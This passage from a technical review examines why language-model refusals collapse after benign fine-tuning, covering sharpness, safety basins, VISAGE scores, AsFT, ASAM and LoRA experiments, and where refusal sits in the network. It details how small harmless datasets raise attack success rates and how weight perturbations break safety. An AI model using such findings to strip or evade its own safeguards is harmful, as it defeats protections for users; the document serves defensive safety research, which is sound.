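Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, 2026) attribute much of this fragility to the falling learning rate at the end of pretraining. They estimated sharpness by adding random noise to a model's weights and measuring how much its predictions changed. In SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant, then rose steeply when the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

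The timing suggests that the falling learning rate causes the sharpness, but Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved it. The falling rate also can't be the whole explanation, because Jacob Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run in their small-model experiments, and the models with longer pretraining were still more fragile.

Rofin and colleagues also found that lower learning rates during fine-tuning preserved more general ability when the starting model and training loss were the same. They tested this in four models with about a billion weights each. They argue that a larger step changes the model's internal representations in proportion to the step's size but reduces the loss less than proportionally. Starting from a sharper model acts much like raising the learning rate. The comparison used training loss rather than performance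 on unseen examples, so it doesn't show which rate gives the best balance in practice.

If a falling learning rate makes models sharper, keeping it constant should help. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1B and 8B models in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Without the final decay, the models scored lower on pretraining benchmarks than the best alternative, by 1.7 points at 1B and 0.8 points at 8B. After fine-tuning on general instructions, they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher.

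At 1B parameters, models trained with a falling learning rate had a Hessian trace two to three times higher than those trained without one. Across the schedules Yano and colleagues tried at that size, the trace correlated at −0.71 with performance after fine-tuning, though they note that the sample was small. The study extends the case for flatter pretraining to 8B models, but its scores combine old and new abilities, so they don't show how much of the gain came from less forgetting.

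### Why these results don't settle the question of refusal

Neither Li and colleagues nor Watts and colleagues measured refusal after fine-tuning, and their measures of forgetting could easily miss that a model had stopped refusing. Pretraining loss is an average over ordinary web text. If refusals made up one token in 100,000 of that text, and fine-tuning raised the loss on those tokens by 5, each would become about 150 times less likely, but the average loss would rise by only 0.00005. That is much smaller than the 0.1 increase from fine-tuning on StarCoder, even with SAM.

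Benchmark averages can also hide large changes in individual scores. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on Open-Platypus without SAM, its scores on a reading test changed by less than two points, while its score on a set of science questions fell from 80.4 to 50.4. Refusals can weaken separately from these abilities. Guo and colleagues found that small amounts of benign fine-tuning weakened refusals without a matching decline in MMLU, which fell only in larger runs. ASAM slowed the early loss of refusals but was less effective at 5,000 examples.

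The order of training also matters, because a developer using Watts and colleagues' method would flatten the model before teaching it to refuse. Safety training would then move the weights again, and the flatness of the pretraining loss might not carry over to the loss on refusals. Mehta and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging, because a flat starting point helped their classifiers retain performance on tasks learned later.

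A direct test would give the SAM and ordinary versions of a model such as OLMo-2-1B the same safety training, fine-tune both on harmless data until they had learned it equally well, and compare their attack success rates (ASR). A search for follow-up work found no such study. *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies flatness in models that control robots, but it concerns following instructions rather than refusing them.

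Other researchers have run the refusal half of this experiment with different changes to training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) built safety into the pretraining data and found that its models complied with only slightly more harmful requests after fine-tuning on GSM8K, while models that received safety training only after pretraining did much worse. This shows that pretraining choices can affect how well refusals survive fine-tuning, although the method did not aim for flatness.

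*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) comes closer to flattening refusal itself. Its safety training method favours models whose safety reward, a score for safe behaviour, stays high when their outputs change somewhat. In Mistral and Qwen models, this preserved more of the reward during later fine-tuning on Alpaca. The method flattens the safety reward with respect to changes in the model's outputs, so the result doesn't show that a flatter pretraining loss would protect refusals.

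## Measurements of refusal when weights are perturbed

Researchers can measure how flat refusal is without fine-tuning a model at all. They change its weights by hand and count how many harmful requests the altered model answers. Plotting the attack success rate (ASR) against the size of the change gives a safety landscape, which Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They draw one as follows:

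1. Pick a random direction by sampling a number for every weight from a normal distribution.
2. Rescale the direction so that its length in each layer equals the length of that layer's weights.
3. Add α times the direction to the weights. With α = 0.1, each layer moves by 10% of its own length.
4. Give the altered model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench and compute the ASR, counting any answer without a refusal phrase as a success.
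5. Repeat for values of α between −0.5 and 0.5, then for other random directions.

The rescaling in step 2 partly answers Dinh and colleagues' objection, because a layer with weights three times as large gets a perturbation three times as large.

### The safety basin

Although fine-tuning easily breaks refusals, Peng and colleagues found that moving the weights did not immediately raise the attack success rate (ASR). In Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, the ASR stayed near its original level for some distance around the aligned checkpoint, then rose abruptly. They called the flat region a safety basin. It also appeared when a classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged the answers, and it was wider in Llama-2-13B-chat than in the 7B version.

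A high ASR outside the basin can mean that the model complies with harmful requests or that it produces gibberish, which this scoring also counts as a successful attack. At α = −0.25 in one direction, Llama-2 correctly added up a startup's spending but also wrote guidelines for spreading computer viruses. At −0.5 and 0.5, it replied to both requests with gibberish.

*Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that standard safety training can leave refusals fragile even to random weight noise and quantization, so the basin may be less universal than Peng and colleagues believed.

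They also thought the basin shape was unique to safety, because scores on three academic subjects changed more gradually. But Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found basins for maths, coding and general knowledge too. Chen and colleagues scored each generated answer as right or wrong. When they used likelihoods instead, the landscape was smooth. The basin's sharp edge therefore comes at least partly from the scoring. A model's probabilities can shift considerably before its answer changes. Chen and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation. When they made nine noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B, all nine still refused a hacking request, though the wording changed.

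### The VISAGE score

Peng and colleagues summarise a landscape with a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of (100 − ASR), over sampled points where the ASR is below 100

VISAGE scores are averaged over three random directions, with α sampled evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. A higher score indicates a safer model. Llama-3 scored highest, followed by Llama-2, Mistral and Vicuna. Before any perturbation, all four had attack success rates between 0.2% and 2.5% on the full set of 520 AdvBench requests, so VISAGE separated models that otherwise looked similar.

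However, the ranking depends on the system prompt:

| Model | Default prompt | Llama-2's prompt | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | none exists | 90.4 | 81.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 85.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 82.0 | 73.7 | 64.9 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.4 | 81.6 | 73.6 |

The published ranking uses each model's default prompt, except that Llama-3, which has none, gets Llama-2's. If all four models get the same prompt, or none, Vicuna moves above Mistral. Each model's weights are the same under every prompt, so the score depends on both the model and its prompt. Vicuna's score with its default prompt is also uncertain, because another table in the paper lists it as 73.3.

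VISAGE also doesn't measure how wide a basin is. Suppose one model refuses everything up to α = 0.1 and another up to α = 0.4, and each answers everything beyond its limit. The definition leaves out points where the ASR is 100, so both models score 100. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and leave width to future work.

They tested whether VISAGE predicts durability by fine-tuning two models, Llama-2 and Vicuna, on harmful examples:

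| Harmful examples | Llama-2 ASR | Vicuna ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| 100 | 95.4% | 96.7% |

Llama-2 had the higher VISAGE score and the lower attack success rate each time. But with only two models, a score unrelated to attack success rate would still rank them correctly half the time. The gap in attack success rate was also smaller after fine-tuning on 100 examples (1.3 points) than before any fine-tuning.

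None of these runs used purely harmless data. The closest ones mixed 100 harmful examples with 100 safety examples, after which the ASR was 0.2% for Llama-2 and 1.3% for Vicuna. Peng and colleagues showed that the mixture kept Llama-2 inside its basin, while the harmful examples alone moved it out. Training on this mixture is more like replay than benign fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether a model with a higher score keeps more of its refusals when a customer trains it on ordinary data.

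### The narrow safety basin

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, replaced the random directions with two chosen ones. The alignment direction is the chat model's weights minus its base model's weights. They got a harmful direction from the change in the chat model's weights after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples. For each direction, they measured the largest α at which the model stayed safe.

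| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Llama-2 tolerated a move of about 13% of the norm of each layer's weights in the alignment direction but only 1% (0.0099) in the harmful direction. The smaller figure is rough because Yang and colleagues tested 100 steps between −0.5 and 0.5. One step is therefore about 0.01, and the true limit could be nearly twice as far. Even so, the basin is clearly much narrower in the harmful direction.

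They then treat movement perpendicular to the alignment direction as a proxy for harmful movement, which the measurements don't justify. In a space with billions of dimensions, a random direction is also almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, yet Peng and colleagues found wide basins in random directions. Movement within the alignment directions isn't reliably safe, as Ponkshe and colleagues found with harmful updates.

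Chen and colleagues plotted the safety landscape along a harmless update, which Yang and colleagues did not do. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca for one pass and extended the resulting weight change in a straight line. The safety basin was narrower in this direction than in random directions, though they show this only in a plot. In a separate test, they followed the gradient from a set of secure code examples and found a wider safety basin than for code with hidden vulnerabilities. So how far the weights can safely move depends on the data, and the edge of the basin can be closer in the direction of a harmless update than in a random direction.

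### Constraining the update

AsFT, also a fine-tuning method, adds a penalty, λ‖C⊥ΔW‖², to the loss on the new task. ΔW is the change in a weight matrix, and C⊥ is meant to keep only the part of that change outside the alignment directions. Most of the tests mix harmful examples into the training data, but some use 1,000 harmless examples alone. All results below are for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Harmless data and training | Unsafe answers, ordinary | Unsafe answers, AsFT | Task score, ordinary | Task score, AsFT |
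|---|---|---|---|---|
| News classification, LoRA | 2.4% | 1.6% | 82.9 | 83.0 |
| News classification, full | 2.4% | 1.8% | 89.2 | 88.7 |
| School maths, LoRA | 8.8% | 2.4% | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| General instructions, LoRA | 5.4% | 2.8% | 47.8 | 57.2 |

The clearest benefit was on maths, where unsafe answers fell by 6.4 points, but accuracy also fell by 1.4. The differences on news are too small to mean much. Most of the paper's safety scores are multiples of 0.4, as they would be with 250 test requests, so a difference of 0.8 points would be two answers. When Yang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as the judge, it flagged no unsafe answers from either LoRA model trained on news, so there was little damage for AsFT to prevent.

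It's also unclear whether AsFT works by controlling the direction of the update. To save computation, Yang and colleagues approximate the projection onto the alignment directions by ddᵀ/‖d‖, where d is the difference between the chat and base weights in one matrix. They report that d has an effective rank of about 700, meaning its singular values add up to about 700 times the largest. For a matrix of rank 4,096, the approximation's largest eigenvalue is therefore at most about ‖d‖/120, whereas a true projection has eigenvalues of 0 and 1.

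Safety training probably changes each matrix by a length far below 120. If so, the approximation is close to zero and the penalty applies to almost the entire update, whatever its direction. AsFT would then work mainly by keeping the weights close to where they started. This would also explain why penalising movement along the alignment direction instead, as Yang and colleagues did in an ablation, didn't reduce harmful answers, since that penalty would have been almost zero.

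### Why a wide random basin guarantees so little

A random slice measures a kind of average flatness, rather than flatness along the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights. Chen and colleagues' measurements show that the two can differ greatly.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B still gave safe answers to at least 90% of AdvBench requests after normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 was added to every weight. Across about 7 billion weights, this noise has a length of about 0.003 × √7,000,000,000, or 251, but its component along any fixed direction is typically only about 0.003.

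Chen and colleagues adapt a theorem from research on adversarial examples to bound the loss of safety from fine-tuning. If a noisy copy of the model answers safely 90% of the time, then after a displacement of length D in any direction, a noisy copy still does so at least

Φ(1.28 − D/0.003)

of the time, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The guarantee is 61% when D is 0.003 and only 2% when D is 0.01. A model that withstands random moves of length 251 therefore has almost no guaranteed protection against a move of 0.01 in the worst direction. Widening the basin improves the guarantee, but the basin would have to become hundreds of times wider to cover a typical fine-tuning run.

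Chen and colleagues measured how far several versions of Qwen2.5-7B lay from the original:

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful AdvBench data | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.14 |
| Qwen's official long-context version | 152 |

All four distances are below 251, which Chen and colleagues take to confirm that fine-tuning within the basin doesn't compromise a model's abilities. But they don't report an attack success rate (ASR) for these runs, and other evidence suggests that fine-tuning can compromise safety. Guo and colleagues found that just 100 Alpaca examples could raise the ASR of a safety-trained Llama 3 model from 0% to 59.6%. Even the harmful run moved the weights by less than a three-thousandth of the basin's radius, yet safety collapsed rapidly in the harmful direction.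 Peng and colleagues had the same problem when plotting fine-tuning paths. They had to use the line between the original and fine-tuned weights because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the path and would miss it.

### Curvature at the centre and distance to the edge

The abrupt edge creates a further problem, even if the direction of fine-tuning is known. Consider two invented losses, where x is the distance from the aligned checkpoint along that direction:

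- Model A: ½x² + (x/0.1)²⁰
- Model B: ½x² + (x/0.5)²⁰

A and B both have a curvature of exactly 1 at the centre. At a distance of 0.05, both losses have risen by about 0.00125. At 0.1, A's loss has risen by 1.005 and B's by only 0.005. B's loss doesn't rise by 1 until the distance is almost 0.5, so its edge is about five times as far from the centre as A's.

Neither the Hessian at the checkpoint nor SAM's sharpness measure with a radius of 0.05 distinguishes these models. Yet if fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.2, A stops refusing but B doesn't. Even halving the curvature at the centre of A's basin would hardly move the basin's edge. The attack success rate is less informative than either measure because it barely changes inside the basin, so its curvature at the centre is close to zero wherever the edge is.

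Curvature at the centre could still predict durability if models with flatter centres also tended to have more distant edges. Researchers would have to measure both in many models to establish this.

### Whether basin width predicts durability

A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measured basin width in several aligned models, fine-tuned them all on harmless data and compared the results.

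The closest evidence is about general forgetting in a small GPT-2 model. Chen and colleagues pretrained versions of the model with different methods, then tested how well each resisted noise and fine-tuning. The version trained with noise added to its weights did best on both tests at the largest distances tried. A version trained with a small amount of dropout resisted noise much better than the ordinary version, but it forgot more at the largest fine-tuning distance on all four datasets. So even among these closely related models, resistance to noise didn't reliably predict which would forget less.

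Other predictors, such as Springer and colleagues' Overlap Score, take the new task into account. *LoX* (2025) proposes one based on how prominent the main directions of safety training remain in the fine-tuned weights. After fine-tuning on school maths, models in which those directions remained more prominent had lost less safety. The attack success rate was 33% in the model aligned with 22,500 examples and 15% in the one aligned with 65,600. The *LoX* measure requires the fine-tuned weights, so a developer can't use it to choose a checkpoint before fine-tuning.

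A developer could instead fine-tune each candidate checkpoint on a range of harmless datasets and measure how far the weights can move in each resulting direction before refusal fails. This would test directions that customers' fine-tuning might plausibly take, although a new dataset could still move the weights in a direction where refusal fails after a smaller change.

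## Tests of sharpness-aware training on refusal after benign fine-tuning

None of the safety-basin studies fine-tuned a range of aligned checkpoints on harmless data to see which ones kept their refusals. Guo and colleagues came closer in September 2026, when they fine-tuned six versions of two chat models on ordinary instructions, measured how the curvature of the safety loss changed, and tried sharpness-aware training as a remedy.

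They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose developers had already given them safety training. They made two more versions of each by training it on either 256 or about 10,000 further safety examples. The larger set paired prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of harmful requests and answers, with refusals written by GPT-4o. They then fine-tuned each version on 100 to 5,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly for five passes, with two random seeds. To measure the attack success rate (ASR), they used GPT-4o mini to judge the answers to HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests written by Qi and colleagues. The table shows the results after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and scores on the academic exam MMLU.

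| Model | Extra safety examples | ASR before | ASR after Alpaca | ASR after Dolly | MMLU before | MMLU after Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0 | 6.2% | 75.4% | 66.9% | 68.6 | 55.0 |
| Llama | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 71.0% | 66.5 | 52.5 |
| Llama | 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 64.5% | 63.1 | 47.2 |
| Qwen | 0 | 7.3% | 63.6% | 73.6% | 74.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 74.0 | 70.9 |
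| Qwen | 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 73.7 | 68.7 |

Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples raised Llama's attack success rate (ASR) from 6.2% to 75.4%. The versions trained on 256 extra safety examples started at 0%, but for both models and both datasets they ended up less safe than the versions trained on none. Training on ten thousand extra safety examples improved final safety in three of the four comparisons, by 2 to 16 percentage points. An ASR of 0% before fine-tuning was therefore a poor predictor of how many refusals would survive it.

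The method of safety training didn't seem to matter much either. Guo and colleagues also trained a Llama model with direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0% to 67.0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and to 67.9% after 5,000.

The collapse looks smaller on another test set, StrongReject. The extra 10,000 safety examples raised the share of its harmful requests that the model handled safely from 44.8% to 90.5%, and fine-tuning on 100 examples then lowered it to 47.0%. So on StrongReject, fine-tuning roughly cancelled the gain from the extra safety training, while on HEx-PHI it left the model far less safe than the original.

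Part of the collapse might have been a correction of over-refusal. The 10,000 extra examples paired harmful prompts with refusals, and Guo and colleagues don't report whether the resulting models also refused harmless requests. If they did, they would have to unlearn some of that to follow Alpaca's instructions. This can't explain the whole collapse, because the versions with no extra safety training collapsed too.

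### Whether only refusals suffered

Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild compared with the loss of refusals. That is fair for Qwen, which lost 3 to 5 points on MMLU after 100 Alpaca examples, but less so for Llama, which lost 14 to 16. Random guessing would score about 25 on MMLU, so the Llama version with no extra safety training lost nearly a third of its margin above chance after those 100 examples. After 5,000 examples, it scored 28.0, about 3 points above chance.

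The Alpaca data alone can't explain this, because the same model scored 65.3 after LoRA training on the same 5,000 examples. Full fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.00005 and five passes through the data was probably too aggressive for Llama. Its refusals failed along with much else, so Qwen is the better evidence that benign fine-tuning can remove refusals while leaving most other abilities intact.

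To compare refusal with another learned skill, they trained the original models on SciQ, a set of science questions, and then on 100 Alpaca examples. Llama's accuracy on SciQ fell from 90.9% to 77.4% and Qwen's from 96.1% to 91.4%. On a test of knowledge from news articles, Llama's score fell from 46.2 to 39.8 and Qwen's from 39.4 to 37.9. These losses are much smaller than the rise in ASR, though points of accuracy and points of ASR aren't directly comparable. Llama lost more than Qwen on both tests, as it did on MMLU.

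### A flatter safety loss that still collapsed

Guo and colleagues measured sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the empirical Fisher matrix, computed separately for each weight matrix on 100 harmful prompts with refusals as the labels. They focused on the matrix that produces the output of each layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Training on the 10,000 safety examples lowered this sharpness by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers.

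The lower curvature should have helped a lot, because with a hundredth of the curvature, the weights would have to move ten times as far for the quadratic bound to allow the same damage. Yet after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the flatter Llama model still had an attack success rate of 59.6%, compared with 75.4% for the sharper original. On Dolly, the gap was only 2.4 points.

If the measured fall in curvature was real, flatness at the checkpoint gave refusals very little protection. But there is good reason to doubt the measurement. The 100 prompts came from the same set of 10,000 on which the model had just been trained, for five passes, to reproduce GPT-4o's exact refusals. The original Llama may also refuse such a prompt, but in its own words, so GPT-4o's wording would be unlikely and its gradient large. After training, that wording is very likely and its gradient small, whether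 or not the refusal has become harder to undo.

A simple case shows how far confidence alone can lower this measure. Suppose a model chooses between a first token that begins a refusal and one that begins a helpful answer. Let s be the refusal token's score minus the other token's score, and let p be the probability of the refusal token, so p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The empirical Fisher with respect to s is (1 − p)², and the exact Fisher is p(1 − p).

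| Probability of refusal | Empirical Fisher | Exact Fisher | Score gap s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 4.6 |

Raising the probability of refusal from 90% to 99% cuts the empirical Fisher a hundredfold and the exact one ninefold. But the log-odds gap that fine-tuning must close before the helpful answer becomes more likely only grows from 2.2 to 4.6. In this example, the more confident refusal is about twice as resistant to fine-tuning, a much smaller gain than the fall in either Fisher suggests.

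Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 examples, sharpness rose 11.2-fold in the last layer but continued to fall in the middle layers. A simple loss of confidence in the refusals doesn't fully explain this, because it should have pushed the gradients in all layers the same way. For SciQ, the last layer's sharpness rose only 1.2-fold. Benign fine-tuning therefore seems to have changed something specific to refusal near the output.

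This sharpening was measured after the refusals had gone, so it's unclear whether it caused the collapse. Measurements at several points during the run could show which came first. The confidence intervals cover five estimates of the Fisher matrix rather than five fine-tuning runs, so they don't show how much the 11.2 figure would vary if the training were repeated.

They also found that a few directions dominate the safety Fisher. In the original model, the largest eigenvalue accounts for 49% of the sum of the top 64, compared with 27% for SciQ. This supports the first part of Springer and colleagues' Alignment Instability Condition, which requires a small number of sensitive directions. But some of the concentration may come from the labels. Refusals tend to start with the same few words, so their gradients would be more alike than those of varied science answers.

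### Choosing examples that conflict less with safety

Another explanation for the collapse is that some harmless examples push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones. To test this, Guo and colleagues used two existing methods to rank Alpaca examples by how much they do so, then fine-tuned Llama on the 100 that did so least.

| Extra safety examples | ASR, random 100 | ASR, least conflict (first method) | ASR, least conflict (second method) |
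|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

The paper concludes that conflict affects how bad the collapse is but isn't necessary for it. The first method provides strong evidence that conflict affects severity. It compares each example's gradient with the gradient from openly harmful examples, and it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 9 to 29 points. The second method did worse than random selection on the version with 10,000 safety examples.

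The second half is harder to accept, because the 100 least conflicting examples in Alpaca may still conflict with safety. Nearly all Alpaca examples train a model to do what the user asks, and Guo and colleagues don't report how much conflict remained. If the refusal loss slopes upward in the general direction of compliance, careful selection within Alpaca would reduce the slope without removing it, so we would expect a partial improvement.

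### ASAM and LoRA during fine-tuning

As possible remedies, Guo and colleagues tried ASAM and LoRA. The table gives the ASR after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

| Model and extra safety examples | Plain, 100 | ASAM, 100 | LoRA, 100 | Plain, 5,000 | ASAM, 5,000 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 0 | 75.4% | 63.3% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 68.5% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 | 85.7% | 77.6% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 67.3% | 58.8% |
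| Llama, 10,000 | 59.6% | 42.1% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 49.4% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, 0 | 63.6% | 32.7% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 60.3% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 | 72.4% | 18.7% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 52.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, 10,000 | 67.5% | 24.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 34.2% | 16.7% |

ASAM lowered the ASR in 11 of the 12 comparisons. At 100 examples, the average reduction was 13 points for Llama and 43 for Qwen. These gains are probably not just noise, since the results for plain fine-tuning of Llama on 100 random Alpaca examples differ by less than 4 points between this table and the test of conflicting examples.

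Guo and colleagues conclude that ASAM's protection weakens with more data. This held for Qwen, where the average reduction in ASR fell to 13 points at 5,000 examples. But for the Llama version with 10,000 safety examples, ASAM lowered the ASR by 17.5 points at 100 examples and 18.2 at 5,000. LoRA gave more protection than ASAM in all six rows, and its protection shrank with more data in each.

These results are the most direct evidence so far that sharpness-aware training can preserve refusals through benign fine-tuning. They provide little evidence about flat checkpoints, because Guo and colleagues used ASAM only in the later fine-tuning. All the runs within each row started from the same aligned checkpoint, and none started from a checkpoint flattened in advance.

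The paper attributes the benefit to lower sharpness near the output, but it reports no curvature for any model trained with ASAM or LoRA. The 11.2-fold rise in the eigenvalue comes from plain fine-tuning alone. The explanation is a guess without the obvious check, which is to measure the same eigenvalue after ASAM.

Alternatively, ASAM and LoRA may have preserved refusals by changing the models less overall. ASAM also helped preserve MMLU scores. After 100 examples, the original Llama scored 59.6 with ASAM and 55.0 without it. With LoRA it scored 68.2, almost the same as before fine-tuning, and its ASR fell from 6.2% to 2.4%. A model that had barely learned from Alpaca would give similar results. Guo and colleagues don't report how well any of the models learned the new data, so we can't compare how much the models forgot for a given amount of learning.

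The training settings differ too:

| Setting | Plain | ASAM | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| Batch size | 20 | 10 | 32 |
| Updates on 100 examples | 25 | 50 | about 20 |

ASAM took twice as many steps as plain fine-tuning at the same learning rate, which would usually move the weights further and so disadvantage ASAM. But its smaller batches may have helped it, since Mirzadeh and colleagues used small batches as one way to reach flatter minima. A plain run with a batch size of 10 would have separated the effect of ASAM from that of batch size. The perturbation radius was 0.05, a standard choice for SAM, but ASAM scales its radius to the size of the weights, so the same number gives a different perturbation. Another value might have worked better or worse.

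LoRA's advantage may also depend on the model, since LoRA hardly helped the small Qwen model that Springer and colleagues trained on 100 random Alpaca examples.

### Where refusal sits in the network

Guo and colleagues think that a developer who wants to flatten the loss on refusals should focus on the weights in the last layers. On their account, a fine-tuned model still represents a harmful request as harmful, but the late layers no longer turn that information into a refusal.

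Their first piece of evidence comes from the logit lens. A transformer passes a running vector from layer to layer and converts the final version into a score for each possible next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the vector at earlier layers. In the aligned model, the score for refusal words overtook the score for compliant words in the late layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose through the network, but the compliance score rose earlier and stayed above it.

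They then used activation patching, which runs both models on the same prompt and copies the running vector from one into the other at a chosen layer. Copying it from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one at the final layer restored 96.9% of the gap between the refusal and compliance scores. The reverse swap removed the aligned model's preference for refusing.

The 96.9% figure does little to locate the damage, because it would be close to 100% almost wherever the damage was. Copying the vector after the final layer carries over everything that earlier layers contributed, and the model then only rescales the vector and multiplies it by the output matrix to get the scores for the first token. How much the effect grows from one layer to the next is a better guide. Guo and colleagues plot this and say that the final layer dominates, but they give no figures for earlier layers.

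Refusals were also easy to bring back. Ten safety examples returned the ASR to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% for the Llama version with 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% for the version with 256.

This makes it unlikely that fine-tuning had erased everything the models had learned about harmful requests. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because an answer that opens with "I'm sorry" tends to continue as a refusal in any language model. Guo and colleagues also don't show how quickly a model with no safety training would learn to refuse from the same ten examples, and a model that refused everything would also score 0%. The repair had some side effects too. After recovery from the 5,000-example runs, the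 versions with 10,000 safety examples lost accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, by 11 points in Llama and 13 in Qwen.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, used a different method to look for refusal, and their results pointed to the middle of the network. They copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They did this with two pairs of models, using prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. Layers 8 to 11 were the best starting point among the blocks of four MLP layers they tried in all six searches, which covered both pairs and three sets of prompts.

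The case for the middle layers is weaker than that makes it sound. In a larger test on the first pair, with 100 harmful prompts, the number of refusals depended on the transplant as follows:

| Weights copied from the safety-trained model | Refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|
| All MLP weights | 61 |
| All attention weights | 8 |
| MLP weights in layers 8–11 | 13 |
| MLP weights in layers 20–23 | 11 |
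| First five layers | 8 |
| Middle five layers | 8 |
| Last five layers | 8 |
| First half of the network | 24 |
| Second half of the network | 44 |

The MLP weights clearly matter more than the attention weights. But layers 8 to 11 beat layers 20 to 23 by only two prompts, the middle five layers did no better than the last five, and the second half of the network did better than the first. In the second pair, the last five layers transferred no refusals, but layers 8 to 11 alone produced at most 2 refusals out of 30 on any set of prompts. Refusal in these models seems to depend on MLP weights spread over much of the network.

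Zong et al. and Guo et al. could both be partly right, since they asked different questions. A transplant tests which weights are enough to create refusals in a model that doesn't refuse, while patching compares a model before and after it stops refusing. Middle layers might detect a harmful request and later layers determine the response, in which case benign fine-tuning could stop the refusals without affecting detection.

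*RefusalGuard* tracks the directions in a model's internal activations that produce refusals, and finds that they shift further as fine-tuning goes on. Harmful requests also activate the original directions less. That would mean fine-tuning damages the refusal signal as well as its route to the output. But the analysis used ten harmful training examples, and harmful data may do a kind of damage that Alpaca doesn't.

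For a developer who wants to flatten the refusal loss, none of this justifies working on the last layer alone.

### Perturbing a model during its safety training

The ASAM experiments didn't test what happens when the developer controls sharpness during safety training. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024), an early method of this kind, borrows SAM's two-step procedure but perturbs each layer's outputs rather than its weights. The reasoning is that if a layer turns an input x into Wx, changing its weights by ΔW shifts its output by ΔWx. A model that still refuses when its layer outputs shift in the worst direction should therefore cope better with changes to its weights. This differs from flatness in the usual sense because many weight changes produce the same shift and the method never measures curvature.

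Huang and colleagues built Vaccine to resist harmful examples hidden in a customer's data, but they also tested it in one condition with no harmful examples. They gave the base version of Llama-2-7B safety training, then fine-tuned it with LoRA to label 1,000 film reviews as positive or negative. *Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) repeated this condition with a version of Vaccine that perturbs only some layers. The table shows the share of answers to harmful requests that a classifier judged unsafe after this fine-tuning.

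| Safety training | Unsafe answers, Huang and colleagues | Unsafe answers, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 70.7% |
| Ordinary | 48.6% | 1.0% |
| Vaccine | 42.4% | 1.2% |
| Targeted Vaccine | not tested | 0.8% |

Vaccine had a 6-point advantage in the first column, but its model already gave unsafe answers to 43.8% of the requests before fine-tuning. Harmless training didn't make the model less safe, though it had little safety to lose. Huang and colleagues don't give the ordinary model's starting score, so that model may have been worse from the beginning. The model with no safety training got the best score of the three, which suggests that this test measured something other than learned refusals.

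The models in the second column started with much better safety training. After fine-tuning, the ordinary model gave unsafe answers to only 1% of the requests, which left little room for a defence to improve on it. If Liu and colleagues used the same number of test requests as the original study, the methods differ by only one or two answers in 500.

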